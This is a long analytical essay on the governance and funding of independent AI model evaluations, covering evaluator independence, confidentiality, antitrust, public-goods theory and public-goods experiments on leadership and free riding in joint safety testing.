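Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies also run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that holding shares or receiving funding, for example, would compromise an evaluator's independence from the developer.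 Anthropic's payments to Accenture are hard to reconcile with that condition, unless Anthropic applies it only to evaluators with the most access.

Non-profits avoid this conflict if they pay for their own work, but then they need donors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that charitable money is too unpredictable and that the companies should pay into a common fund. An evaluator paid from such a fund would depend less on any one company but would still depend on the industry.

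Ending an evaluator's access may give a company even more control than withholding money. Apollo's and Transluce's current assignments have fixed lengths, so OpenAI can end their access by not renewing it. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove a regulator's inspector, whereas Anthropic embedded METR voluntarily. The published descriptions of the arrangement cover Anthropic's limited power to edit METR's reports, but not who can end the arrangement or how much notice they must give. Evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An evaluator that fears losing access may soften its criticism even if nobody asks it to.

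METR's placement at Anthropic has much better publication terms than its June test for OpenAI did. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and if Anthropic asks for a redaction, METR can say what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal, but they might not learn what the employee had described.

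### Antitrust and confidentiality

Antitrust law gives competitors a reason to be careful about testing together. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If companies swapped information about unreleased models, they might learn one another's launch plans. If they agreed to hold back every model that failed a joint test, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit supply, even if their motive was safety.

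But this objection is weaker against sharing test methods or results on public models. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a qualifying research venture against any harm to competition. Members that notify the government also face smaller damages if they lose a lawsuit. The protection doesn't cover everything competitors might discuss, and a company would need legal advice on a particular test. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the most obvious difficulties in 2025 by testing public models and publishing separately. Bowman and colleagues gave practical reasons why such exercises would stay small, such as logistics and unfamiliarity with the other company's models.

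Confidentiality is a more immediate limit. Customer data should stay private, and details of a model's design could help a competitor or a thief. The Frontier Model Forum therefore supports, "where appropriate", outside assessments that are secure and suited to their purpose. Giving more people access creates more opportunities for a leak, but a company that decides for itself what is confidential can also hide an embarrassing result.

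Before the evaluator starts, a company can define which categories of information are confidential. Anthropic did this with METR, limiting redactions to subjects such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. This protects legitimate secrets and makes it harder for the company to invent a new category after an unwelcome finding.

A developer can also use an evaluator that doesn't compete with it. Such an evaluator can sometimes examine material that a competitor can't. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't run tests that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, but in 2026 OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. If several companies use the same evaluator, they also need assurance that it will keep each company's secrets from the others, and, as the Irregular incidents showed, a mistake in its systems can affect all of them.

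## What theory predicts about uneven contributions and lead parties

Canada's institute found that an automated judge often failed to recognise refusals in Farsi. Once the institute network published this finding, any government or company could use it, including those that had done none of the work. Economists have long studied goods like this, such as defence and clean air, which people can enjoy whether or not they pay. Their theory suggests why one member of a joint test might do most of the work, and when that is a problem.

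### Which parts of a joint test are public goods

One person's use of a public good leaves no less for anyone else, and the provider can't keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts goods into four types by whether they have each of these properties. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each type and adds one from AI testing.

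| Type of good | Can the provider exclude others? | Does use leave less for others? | General example | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | An oil reserve | An annotator's working hours |
| Club | Yes | No | A satellite network | A result that members share only with one another |
| Common | No | Yes | Ocean fish | A public set of test questions |
| Public | No | No | A stable climate | A published finding |

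Test questions can be depleted like fish stocks, because each developer that trains its model on them makes them less useful to everyone else. A published finding stays just as useful however many developers use it, although it goes out of date as new models appear.

Anyone who can use a finding for free has less reason to help pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues argue that this free riding leads countries, companies and research institutions to invest too little in AI safety.

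But the people who do the work also get benefits that readers of the report don't. METR, for example, saw the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol because it was testing the model, but its readers did not. Testers also gain skill, since staff who have spent weeks repairing simulated tools will build the next set faster. And they learn the results early, so they can fix their own tools or change their plans before anyone else has read about the problem. Members can keep all of these benefits to themselves, so a joint test produces several private goods as well as a public one.

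Calling safety a public good can also suggest that everyone should pay for it, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that shared responsibility must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and the states with the most influence over them. If a company's model creates the risk, there is a case for charging the company for the test, much as governments charge polluters. A theory of voluntary contributions can explain who is likely to pay when nobody has to, but not who should pay.

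### A model with four members

Suppose four members each decide how much testing to do. A unit of effort, say a month of one person's work, costs 1 to whoever supplies it. Member *i* gets a benefit of *b*<sub>i</sub> ln(*G*), where *G* is the four members' total effort and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each added unit worth less than the one before, so going from 5 units to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. The number *b*<sub>i</sub> measures how much the member cares about the results. It is 10 for the first member, 4 for the second and 3 for each of the other two.

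One more unit of effort is worth about *b*<sub>i</sub>/*G* to member *i*. If the members act separately, each adds effort only while this exceeds the cost of 1. The first member therefore stops when 10/*G* = 1, at *G* = 10. At that point another unit is worth only 0.4 to the second member and 0.3 to each of the others, so they add nothing and free ride on the first member's 10 units.

If the members chose the total together, they would count the benefit to all four. One more unit is worth (10 + 4 + 3 + 3)/*G*, or 20/*G*, to the group, so they would continue until *G* reached 20. Separate decisions therefore produce half as much testing as a joint decision would.

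To reach 20 units, the members have to agree on who pays for them. Doubling the total from 10 to 20 is worth *b*<sub>i</sub> ln(2), or about 0.69*b*<sub>i</sub>, to member *i*, so no member will accept a deal that raises its costs by more than that.

| Member | *b* | Pays when acting separately | Gains if the total doubles | Would pay at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 6.93 | 16.93 |
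| Second | 4 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The three smaller members would pay at most 6.93 of the 20 between them, so the first member would have to pay at least 13.07. The first member would pay at most 16.93. All four would therefore accept a split only if the first member paid between 65% and 85% of the cost.

Some splits that sound fair fall outside this range. If each member paid in proportion to its benefit, the second member would pay 4 for an improvement worth 2.77 to it, and would do better to refuse and keep free riding. Equal payments of 5 each would be even less acceptable to the smaller members.

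Uneven shares and too little testing are therefore separate problems. If the four members did 2.5 units each, their shares would be equal, but the total would still be 10 units, which is too little. If the first member paid 85% of the cost of 20 units, the shares would be very unequal, but the group would do the right amount of testing.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when only total effort matters and payoffs take this general form, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies everything, unless two members tie. It also shows that this member may not be the one with the lowest costs. Suppose one institute has a *b* of 10 and pays 2 per unit, while another has a *b* of 4 and pays 1. Acting separately, the first would supply 5 units and the second none, although the second could do the same work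 for half the cost. The group would do best if the second institute did all the work and the first helped to pay for it.

Adding members doesn't help if they all act separately. A fifth member with a *b* of 3 would raise the best total for the group from 20 to 23, but the first member would still stop at 10. The newcomer's free riding doesn't harm the others, who have as much testing as before, and the group now has more to gain from an agreement.

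### Threats and the order of decisions

The first member could do slightly better by refusing to test at all, if the others believed the refusal. The second member would then supply 4 units, and the first would get 10 ln(4), or 13.86, compared with 10 ln(10) − 10, or 13.03, when it does all the work. The group would have only 4 units of testing instead of 10. Testing would fall by the same amount if the first member lost its budget, which is a real risk of relying on one lead.

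The threat is hard to believe, though. Once the second member has supplied its 4 units, the first gains by adding another 6, so the second may as well wait. The threat works only if the first member can commit to it beforehand, for example by publishing a budget with no money for testing and no way to add any.

Varian concludes that if members commit one after another, the less interested ones should go first. They may commit nothing, but the keenest member then knows that the work depends on its own contribution. If the keenest member goes first, it can commit nothing and leave the work to another member, who will do less of it.

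The simple model wrongly predicts that only one member of the institute network will do any work, but six institutes ran AI models in the agent test. It assumes that one member's effort can replace any other's, that members gain nothing from doing the work itself, and that they don't bargain. With these assumptions relaxed, it predicts that more members will contribute.

### Why large members may pay more than their share

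The classic version of this argument is about military alliances. The larger members of NATO spent a larger percentage of their incomes on defence than the smaller ones. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that this could happen even if every country sensibly followed its own interests, though many Americans blamed it on a lack of responsibility among the allies.

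In one of their examples, Big Atlantis has twice the population and income of Little Atlantis and is otherwise identical. Suppose Big Atlantis supplies twice as much defence, in proportion to its size. Both countries get the same total protection, but another unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, though it costs the same in either country. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, so Big Atlantis will end up supplying more than two-thirds of the total.

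This is less extreme than the four-member model because it allows for income effects. As a country spends more on defence, it has less left for everything else and becomes more reluctant to spend. Big Atlantis therefore stops earlier than it otherwise would, and Little Atlantis may still contribute something. The one exception to the uneven sharing is an all-out war, when a country may want so much defence that it doesn't cut its own spending when an ally spends more. Even then, the alliance spends too little, because each country considers only its own benefit when deciding whether to buy more.

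Olson and Zeckhauser call a member "larger" if it places a higher absolute value on the shared good. National income is only a rough guide to that value. It would be a poor guide in the institute network, since Singapore led all three joint tests and has one of the smaller economies in the group. Singapore may value testing more than its income suggests, perhaps because its people use several languages that English-only tests neglect. But if the only evidence for this is the amount of work Singapore does, the theory can explain any division of work after the fact. A fair test would need a separate measure, such as what each government spent on AI evaluation before the network began.

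Their remedy is to share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to each member's benefit. In the four-member model, the first member could keep paying for the original 10 units and would pay 50% of the cost of each extra unit, while the second paid 20% and the others 15% each. With those shares, every member wants a total of exactly 20 units. The first pays for 15 units in all, the second for 2 and the others for 1.5 each, and all four are better off than before.

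The deal depends on knowing how much each member benefits, which is hard to find out. If the second member claimed that its *b* was 2 instead of 4, its share of each extra unit would fall to about 11%, and the agreed total would fall to 18. It would contribute 0.89 instead of 2, and its net gain from the deal would almost double, from 0.77 to 1.46. Olson and Zeckhauser assume that members have revealed their preferences, but in a real negotiation each has a reason to understate its interest.

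They also say their theory does not show that small countries ought to pay more. Small members give little because it is in their interest, so lecturing them is likely to cause resentment without changing much. Similarly, if a member of a joint test contributes little because its own work would add little to a test that others will run anyway, a different arrangement may change its behaviour, but an appeal to fairness probably won't.

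### Private benefits of doing the work

A contribution can produce both a shared benefit and a private one, which economists call joint products. Olson and Zeckhauser's example is Portugal, which raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola. NATO did not share that aim, but the troops also added to its total strength. Private benefits like this draw contributions from members that would otherwise free ride.

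An institute that annotates Kiswahili answers helps everyone who reads the report, but it also trains its own staff and learns whether a model is safe for its own public. Named authorship may help it recruit staff or persuade a finance ministry to renew its budget. These benefits could explain why so many institutes worked on the agent test, although the reports don't record members' reasons for taking part.

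In the four-member model, suppose that each of the three smaller members does one unit of work for private reasons of this kind. The first member wants a total of 10, so it now supplies only 7. Its share of the testing falls from 100% to 70%, but the total stays at 10. For the total to rise, the first member would need private benefits too, or the smaller members would have to do work that the first couldn't do itself, such as checking answers in a language that nobody at the lead institute speaks.

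Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that some suspicion and disagreement within an alliance may be useful, because private aims lead members to contribute more. In a testing network, an institute that doubts whether the others will test its language properly has a good reason to do the testing itself. Similarly, CAISI's promise to advocate for US interests in the network could give CAISI a reason to keep contributing, though the promise may sound uncooperative. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the benefit has limits, since members that distrust one another coordinate badly.

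The lead also gains private benefits, so counting only its hours and computing overstates its burden. Critics of the idea that small allies exploit large ones, as summarised by the international relations website E-IR, argue that large military spenders gain influence over the others, countries with big defence industries profit from the orders, and a country can use its forces for its own purposes. Similarly, other parties may adopt a testing lead's software, and the lead may build up the most experienced staff and gain a reputation that attracts more partners.

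### Three kinds of shared good

So far, the good has depended on the members' total effort. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual efforts can combine in other ways. The shared result may depend on the smallest contribution, which he calls the weakest-link rule, or on the largest, which he calls the best-shot rule. A good that follows the best-shot rule is called a best-effort good here.

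| Kind of good | What the group gets | Testing task | Effect of a member that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The total of all efforts | Covering many languages | The total is lower by whatever it would have added |
| Best-effort | The largest single effort | Discovering a hard-to-find danger | Usually none |
| Weakest-link | The smallest single effort | Protecting shared secrets | Potentially severe |

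Language coverage is mainly the sum of what members contribute. If one institute tests Farsi and another tests Korean, the group learns about both. A member that does nothing leaves a gap but doesn't undo the others' work. Coverage isn't a pure sum, though, because two institutes that test the same language cover only one, and a month of a Korean speaker's time can't replace a month of a Farsi speaker's. Members therefore have to coordinate even though each can work alone.

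Finding a rare danger is closer to a best-effort good. Once one team has found a way to make a model help with a weapon, a second team adds little by finding it again. It can therefore be efficient for the best-equipped team to do nearly all the searching while others help pay for it or wait for the result. Anthropic's search of its past test runs worked somewhat like this, and it probably helped OpenAI as well.

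However, nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed. If the lead team has a 50% chance of finding the danger and two smaller teams have a 20% chance each, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%, which is 18 percentage points higher than the lead's chance alone. This assumes that their chances are independent, which they won't be if all three use the same software and the same list of known attacks. Smaller teams therefore help most by searching in ways that the lead has not tried.

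Protecting secrets is close to a weakest-link good. If ten members hold the same hidden test questions, a developer could get them through a single careless member. Suppose that nine members each have a 1% chance of leaking the questions in a year, and the tenth has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 27%. Halving the tenth member's risk would lower this to about 18%, while eliminating the risk from the other nine would lower it only to 20%. The lead may therefore do better to pay for the tenth member's security than to improve its own.

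*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar point about companies. It argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI industry, as a nuclear accident might turn the public against every nuclear power station. Each company would bear only part of that damage, so each has too little reason to be careful.

The paper also describes the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that somebody makes a harmful mistake rises with the number of people who can act alone, even if they all mean well. If ten institutes each decide whether to publish a finding that would help an attacker, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. Requiring at least two to agree before anyone publishes would lower the risk but also delay harmless findings.

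The kind of good also affects the temptation to free ride. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-effort goods, and their laboratory results agreed. A member that cuts its effort below everyone else's immediately lowers its own benefit from a weakest-link good. If the good is best-effort, a member loses nothing by stopping when it expects somebody else to do better.

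With a weakest-link good, no member gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so everybody may settle at a low standard even though they would all prefer a higher one. Varian finds that the standard can't rise above what the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost is willing to meet. Larger groups are more likely to include a member with a low ratio, so adding members tends to endanger a weakest-link good, whereas it tends to improve a sum good if some of the newcomers are keen to contribute.

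A passive member of a joint test can thus be harmless in one part of it and dangerous in another. An institute that translates nothing only reduces the number of languages tested, but if it receives the hidden questions and stores them carelessly, it can ruin the test for everyone. The lead can avoid this by not sending the questions to that institute.

### Three ways to govern a network

These economic models explain how much each member is likely to do, but they don't cover who chairs the meetings, settles arguments or decides what to do next. Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance*, look at these tasks in networks of three or more independent organisations with a common goal. They describe three basic forms of governance:

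- In shared governance, the members make decisions together, and no separate office runs the network.
- With a lead organisation, one member coordinates the main activities and decisions.
- With a separate administrative body, the members or a government set up a new organisation whose only job is to run the network.

They propose four conditions that determine which form is likely to work.

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for shared skills |
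|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Low, and centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderate | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

The number of members matters under shared governance because every member has to deal with every other. Ten members form 45 pairs, while a lead organisation in the same group deals with only nine others. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than about six to eight organisations.

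A lead organisation can work with less trust than the other forms because members need to trust only the lead. A separate body needs more trust and more agreement on goals, since the members have to supervise it together. Its main advantage is that a permanent staff can learn to raise money, check quality and settle disputes if the network needs this, whereas a lead's skills may suit its own work better than the network's.

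The institute network fits this scheme fairly well. Three institutes ran the pilot with weekly meetings, which is close to shared governance. When more members joined the work in 2025, Singapore and the UK took charge of most of it. Provan and Kenis expect networks to move from shared governance to a lead or a separate body, and rarely to move back. But one network over two years is weak support, especially as the leads of 2025 had also been leads in the pilot.

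The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a separate administrative body. Three founding companies are too few to need one because of their number alone. Their better reasons are probably that testing and auditing take specialised skills, and that outsiders would be less likely to trust a body run by one of the three.

Provan and Kenis base their propositions on earlier research and their own observations, and they present no new data to test them. Terms such as "moderate trust" are also hard to measure, and the four conditions can point to different forms for the same network. In *Modes of network governance revisited*, Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues reviewed the empirical papers that cite the theory and found that it had become an established research agenda over about 15 years. However, widespread use of the theory's vocabulary doesn't show that its predictions are right,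 and the review is not fully independent because Kenis is an author of both works.

### The case for a lead

A lead party saves work that members would otherwise repeat. Suppose a testing platform takes 12 months of staff time to build and one month to learn. Nine institutes would need 108 months in total if each built its own, but only 20 if one built it and the other eight learned to use it. The results are also easier to compare, because everyone has used the same tool and scoring rules.

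A lead also saves time on decisions. Provan and Kenis describe a common problem with shared governance, in which members begin with enthusiasm, tire of the meetings and leave a small group to do most of the work. The network then becomes centralised, although no one chose the people in charge. Appointing a lead openly at least lets members know whom to hold responsible.

The savings come with a risk, because a lead working alone has no second result to expose a mistake like the one in Singapore's maths score in the pilot. A single lead is most useful for tasks that need consistency, and less useful for checking whether the answer is correct.

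### How a lead can capture the agenda

A lead that pays for most of a test will prefer to test what matters most to itself. Provan and Kenis warn that a network with a lead organisation may come to focus on the lead's needs, and that the other members may then become less committed. Blomquist and colleagues argue similarly that powerful states may provide safety standards for everyone but design them mainly to serve their own interests and preserve their technological advantage.

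This can happen without any bad intent. Suppose the four members in the earlier model can test either cyberattacks or harmful answers in different languages, but not both. The values of *b* are 10, 4, 3 and 3 for cyberattacks, as before, and 8, 6, 6 and 6 for languages. If the first member does all the work, it will do 10 units on cyberattacks or 8 on languages. Its own net benefit is 13.03 from cyberattacks and 8.64 from languages, so it chooses cyberattacks. But the net benefit for the four members together is 36.05 from cyberattacks and 46.07 from languages, so the lead's choice is worse for the group.

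The smaller members could change this by offering to do part of the work. If they did 5 of the 8 units on languages, the lead would do only 3, and its net benefit would be 13.64, slightly more than it gets from testing cyberattacks alone. The smaller members would gain 14.40 from the change of topic, before subtracting the 5 units of work. In this example, they can gain design authority by doing more of the work.

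Olson and Zeckhauser describe bargains in alliances, where some countries supply more forces in return for influence over policy, and others give up influence so that their allies will carry more of the cost. They add that the difference in contributions then grows, because countries that get the policy they want value the alliance more and contribute more, while those that gave way value it less and contribute less. An institute may therefore do little in a joint test because the lead chose a subject the institute doesn't need. Someone who saw only the small contribution might conclude that the institute had never been interested.

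The bargain also requires a member to have something to offer. An institute with four staff and no computing power can't take over five-eighths of a test, even if it would much prefer a different subject. The lead will still choose the subject unless it gives the institute a say for some other reason, such as wanting to cover the institute's languages or put the institute's name on the report.

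## What controlled experiments show about leaders and free riders

In a laboratory, researchers can give some groups a leader and others none, and compare how much their members contribute. Records of real joint tests can't show what an institute would have done under a different lead or with no lead. Economists usually run such experiments with the public-goods game, in which each player chooses between keeping money and paying it into a project that benefits everyone.

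### One round of the game

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used a typical version. Each of four players gets 20 tokens, which the experimenters later exchange for money, and decides how many to put into the project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, whoever put it there. A player who contributes *g* tokens earns 20 − *g* + 0.4*G*, where *G* is the group's total contribution.

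| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each player who keeps 20 earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 80 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Four | 32 | – | 128 |

A contributed token pays the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. A player therefore earns 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them, whatever the others do. If all four players keep their tokens, each earns 20 instead of the 32 they would earn if everyone contributed everything.

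In the theoretical model of joint testing, the most eager member gained enough to pay for some work alone. In the experimental setting, no participant gains that much, so self-interested participants would be expected to contribute nothing.

### Players who give if others give

Real players do contribute, and Fischbacher and colleagues tested whether their contributions depend on what others give. They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each whole-number average, from 0 to 20 tokens, given by the other three members of their group. A die then picked one player in each group whose table would count, so a generous answer could cost real money. Because the students played only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation.

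Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. With so few students, the true share of conditional cooperators in a similar population could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) reviewed a wider set of experiments and also found many conditional cooperators alongside a significant minority of free riders.

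The conditional cooperators usually gave a little less than the others. Only 12% of their table entries were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest this could explain why contributions usually fall when a group plays repeatedly.

Suppose three conditional cooperators share a group with one free rider, who gives nothing. Each cooperator gives 90% of what the other three players averaged in the previous round. If the cooperators start at 10 tokens, each sees an average of 6.7 and gives 6 in the next round, then 3.6, then 2.2. Without the free rider, they would still be giving 7.3 in the fourth round.

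By the end, an observer who saw only the contributions would struggle to tell the cooperators from the free rider. Similarly, the record of a joint test can't show why a member is passive. Fischbacher and colleagues could tell cooperators from free riders because they asked about hypothetical situations.

### A leader who contributes first

In most leadership experiments, one player contributes first and the others see the amount before deciding their own contributions. This leader only sets an example and has no say over the project or its payoffs.

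*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the original data from 14 experiments that chose leaders at random and kept groups together throughout. Eleven of these also included groups without a leader. Across the 369 groups in those eleven, players contributed an average of 38% of their tokens without a leader and 51% with one. Adjusting for differences between the experiments reduced the estimated effect of having a leader from about 13 percentage points to 11.

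Leaders gave 60% of their tokens and followers gave 48%, which is 80% as much. A separate meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), similarly found that followers give about 79% of what the leader gives.

If these averages applied to the 20-token game, each player would earn roughly 24.5 tokens in a group without a leader. In a group with one, followers would earn roughly 26.7 and the leader 24.3. The followers would get all of the gain from having a leader, which may be why Eichenseer found few players willing to lead. A lead in a joint test may be more willing because of private benefits that these games leave out.

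Contributions also fell more slowly in groups with leaders, but this result depends on a single experiment, one of several by Eisenkopf himself. Without it, the difference is no longer statistically significant. The evidence for the overall increase in contributions is stronger.

The evidence conflicts on whether one player should stay leader. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's meta-analysis found that groups with a permanent leader gave 13 to 17 percentage points more than groups that rotated the role. But *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006) compared permanent and rotating leaders directly and found no significant difference. This direct comparison deserves more weight, because the experiments in the meta-analysis also differed in other ways. It gives no reason to expect that rotating the lead would reduce the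 other members' effort, although real leads also have skills and equipment that are hard to hand over.

Larger groups contributed more in the meta-analysis. This offers only limited reassurance to six companies thinking of testing one another's models, because most of the experiments used groups of three or four, and a bigger group has more to gain from each token if the return per player stays the same. Eisenkopf and Kölpin also found that followers responded less consistently to the leader in larger groups.

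### What the leader knows

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested whether a leader's example works because it gives followers information. They had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play 18 rounds in pairs, changing partners often. A player could keep 40 pence or contribute, which paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability. When the payment was 30 pence, a contributor ended up 10 pence worse off than if they had kept the money, while the partner gained 30.

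The leader always knew the value. The researchers varied whether the follower knew it too, and whether the follower saw the leader's choice. The table gives the average number of contributions per session, out of a possible 216.

| | Follower can't see the leader's choice | Follower sees the leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader knows the value | 76.75 | 117.25 |
| Both know the value | 86.50 | 80.75 |

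When only the leader knew the value, letting the follower see the leader's choice raised contributions by about half. Followers copied 81% of the leaders' contributions and 92% of their refusals. Leaders seem to have expected this. When the value was 30 pence, they contributed 75% of the time if the follower could see their choice and 15% if not.

When both players knew the value, letting the follower see the leader's choice did not significantly change total contributions. At 30 pence, leaders contributed slightly more often than when their choice was hidden, but most still refused. Followers almost never contributed after a refusal, so their contribution rate fell from 27% to 9%.

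This seems to contradict the meta-analysis, where a leader's example usually helped even though followers generally knew what the project was worth. One likely reason is that Potters and colleagues kept changing the pairs, so a generous leader rarely met the same follower again. The groups in the meta-analysis stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds. Members of the institute network also meet repeatedly, so they are more like the fixed groups.

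The information effect probably matters most when one member has better access than the others. If an institute has studied an unreleased model and then assigns half its staff to testing one risk, the other members can infer that the risk is serious. They learn less if the institute has only read the same public report they have.

Varian predicts that a keen member who goes first may leave the work to others. Most of the experiments can't test this, because each token contributed to the project is worth the same however many are already there. In safety testing, extra work is often worth less once others have done some. Potters and colleagues note that going first often lowers contributions in models where value falls in this way, and that an earlier experiment with a less uniform payoff rule found no gain from going first.

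### Volunteers, rewards and exclusion

Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, compared several kinds of leader. The 384 students played in 96 groups of four, and each player received 25 tokens per round. After 16 rounds, and again after 20, most groups with a leader voted on whether to keep one, and all four players had to agree.

| Kind of group | Average contribution, rounds 1–16 | Groups approving a leader, first vote | Groups approving a leader, second vote |
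|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 10.0 | No vote | No vote |
| Leader can reward one player | 14.2 | 5 of 19 | 9 of 19 |
| Leader can exclude one player | 20.8 | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Any player may volunteer to lead | 15.7 | 7 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Experimenters impose the leader | 8.7 | No vote | No vote |
| Leader contributes last | 10.9 | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

The groups with imposed leaders followed the same order of leadership as the groups with volunteers, but contributed little more than half as much. Volunteering may have encouraged followers by showing that the leader was willing to take a risk. It may also have attracted more generous players, who would have given more in any role. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Members of the institute network volunteer for parts of their tests, so the result for volunteers is more relevant to them.

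The power to exclude had the largest effect. A leader with this power could exclude one player from the project for the next round, and usually chose a player who had given less than the others. The excluded player still received 25 tokens but got nothing from the project. Rivas and Sutter took these results and those for groups without a leader from the earlier experiment by Güth and colleagues, so the two studies don't independently confirm the effect.

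The cost of excluding a player depends on how much that player was contributing. If all four players contribute 25 tokens, each earns 40. If the others then exclude one of them, that player earns 25 and the other three earn 30 each. If the excluded player was contributing nothing, the other three earn 30 either way, while the free rider's earnings drop from 55 to 25. Excluding a complete free rider therefore costs the others nothing, but excluding someone who gives only a little less than the rest is expensive.

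Expulsion would be a weaker threat in the institute network because an expelled member could still read the published findings and would lose only the private benefits of taking part, such as early results. The network would also lose any language skills that only that institute had, whereas players in the game contribute interchangeable tokens.

### Punishment by the other players

Group members can punish free riders without a leader. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players punished free riders heavily even when they had nothing material to gain, and they gave heavier punishments to those who fell further below the group's standard.

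It is surprising that players punish free riders, because punishment is itself a public good and a purely self-interested player would leave it to others. Yu and Kocher (2020) describe a general finding that cooperation declines over time unless a group can enforce it, for example through punishment.

Gürerk and co-authors found that contributions rose more when leaders could reward or punish individual players than when leaders set an example. Adding an example to either power brought no further improvement. This suggests that a lead able to reward or punish participants might not need to do the most work itself. Leads of voluntary joint tests rarely have such power, so their own effort may matter more.

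Punishment can also be misdirected. Rivas and Sutter, like Fehr and Gächter before them, observed a few low contributors punishing high contributors. Mistaken punishment could be more common in joint tests, where members often can't see how much work the others have done.

### Agreeing to a leader or a binding rule

Groups did not always accept leaders who would have made them better off. Güth and colleagues found that only a minority of groups managed to install a leader, although groups with leaders earned much more. In Rivas and Sutter's experiment, 6 of the 14 groups whose leader could exclude players failed to approve that leader in the first vote, even after 16 rounds of high contributions.

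The unanimity rule accounts for some of these failures. If players vote independently and each has an 87% chance of saying yes, all four will say yes only about 57% of the time, which is the share of groups that approved an excluding leader in the first vote. Under majority rule, more groups would have had a leader, but some players would have had to accept a leader they had voted against.

These votes applied to the whole group, so nobody could stay outside and still benefit. A voluntary standards body faces a harder problem. In the 20-token game, suppose players can sign an agreement to contribute everything. Two signatories would earn 16 each, less than the 20 they would have without an agreement. Three would earn 24 each, so they would gain by signing, but the player who stayed outside would earn 44, which is 12 more than that player would earn by joining.

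If everyone acts from self-interest, therefore, three will sign the agreement and one will stay out. But a signatory who resents the outsider could withdraw, and the agreement would collapse if the other two then gave up as well. In that case, the signatory who withdrew would lose 4 tokens and the outsider 24. How often people would do this depends on how much they dislike unequal results, which can't be predicted from the payoffs alone. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face a similar choice if Meta stays out while benefiting from public trust that the other companies have paid to build.

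### Unequal members and different ideas of fairness

In most of these games the players are equal, so a fair share is easy to recognise. Suppose instead that one player has 40 tokens and the other three have 20 each, and they want to contribute 50 in total. At least three rules could seem fair:

| Rule | Larger player gives | Each smaller player gives | Larger player earns | Each smaller player earns |
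|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 12.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| Equal proportions | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Equal earnings | 27.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

The larger player does best under equal amounts, and the smaller players do best under equal earnings. The players may also misjudge one another. If the larger player gives 12.5 tokens, it matches the smaller players' contributions but looks like a partial free rider to anyone who believes in proportional shares. Conditional cooperators who hold that belief might then cut their own contributions, and players who can punish might punish someone who thinks they have contributed their full share.

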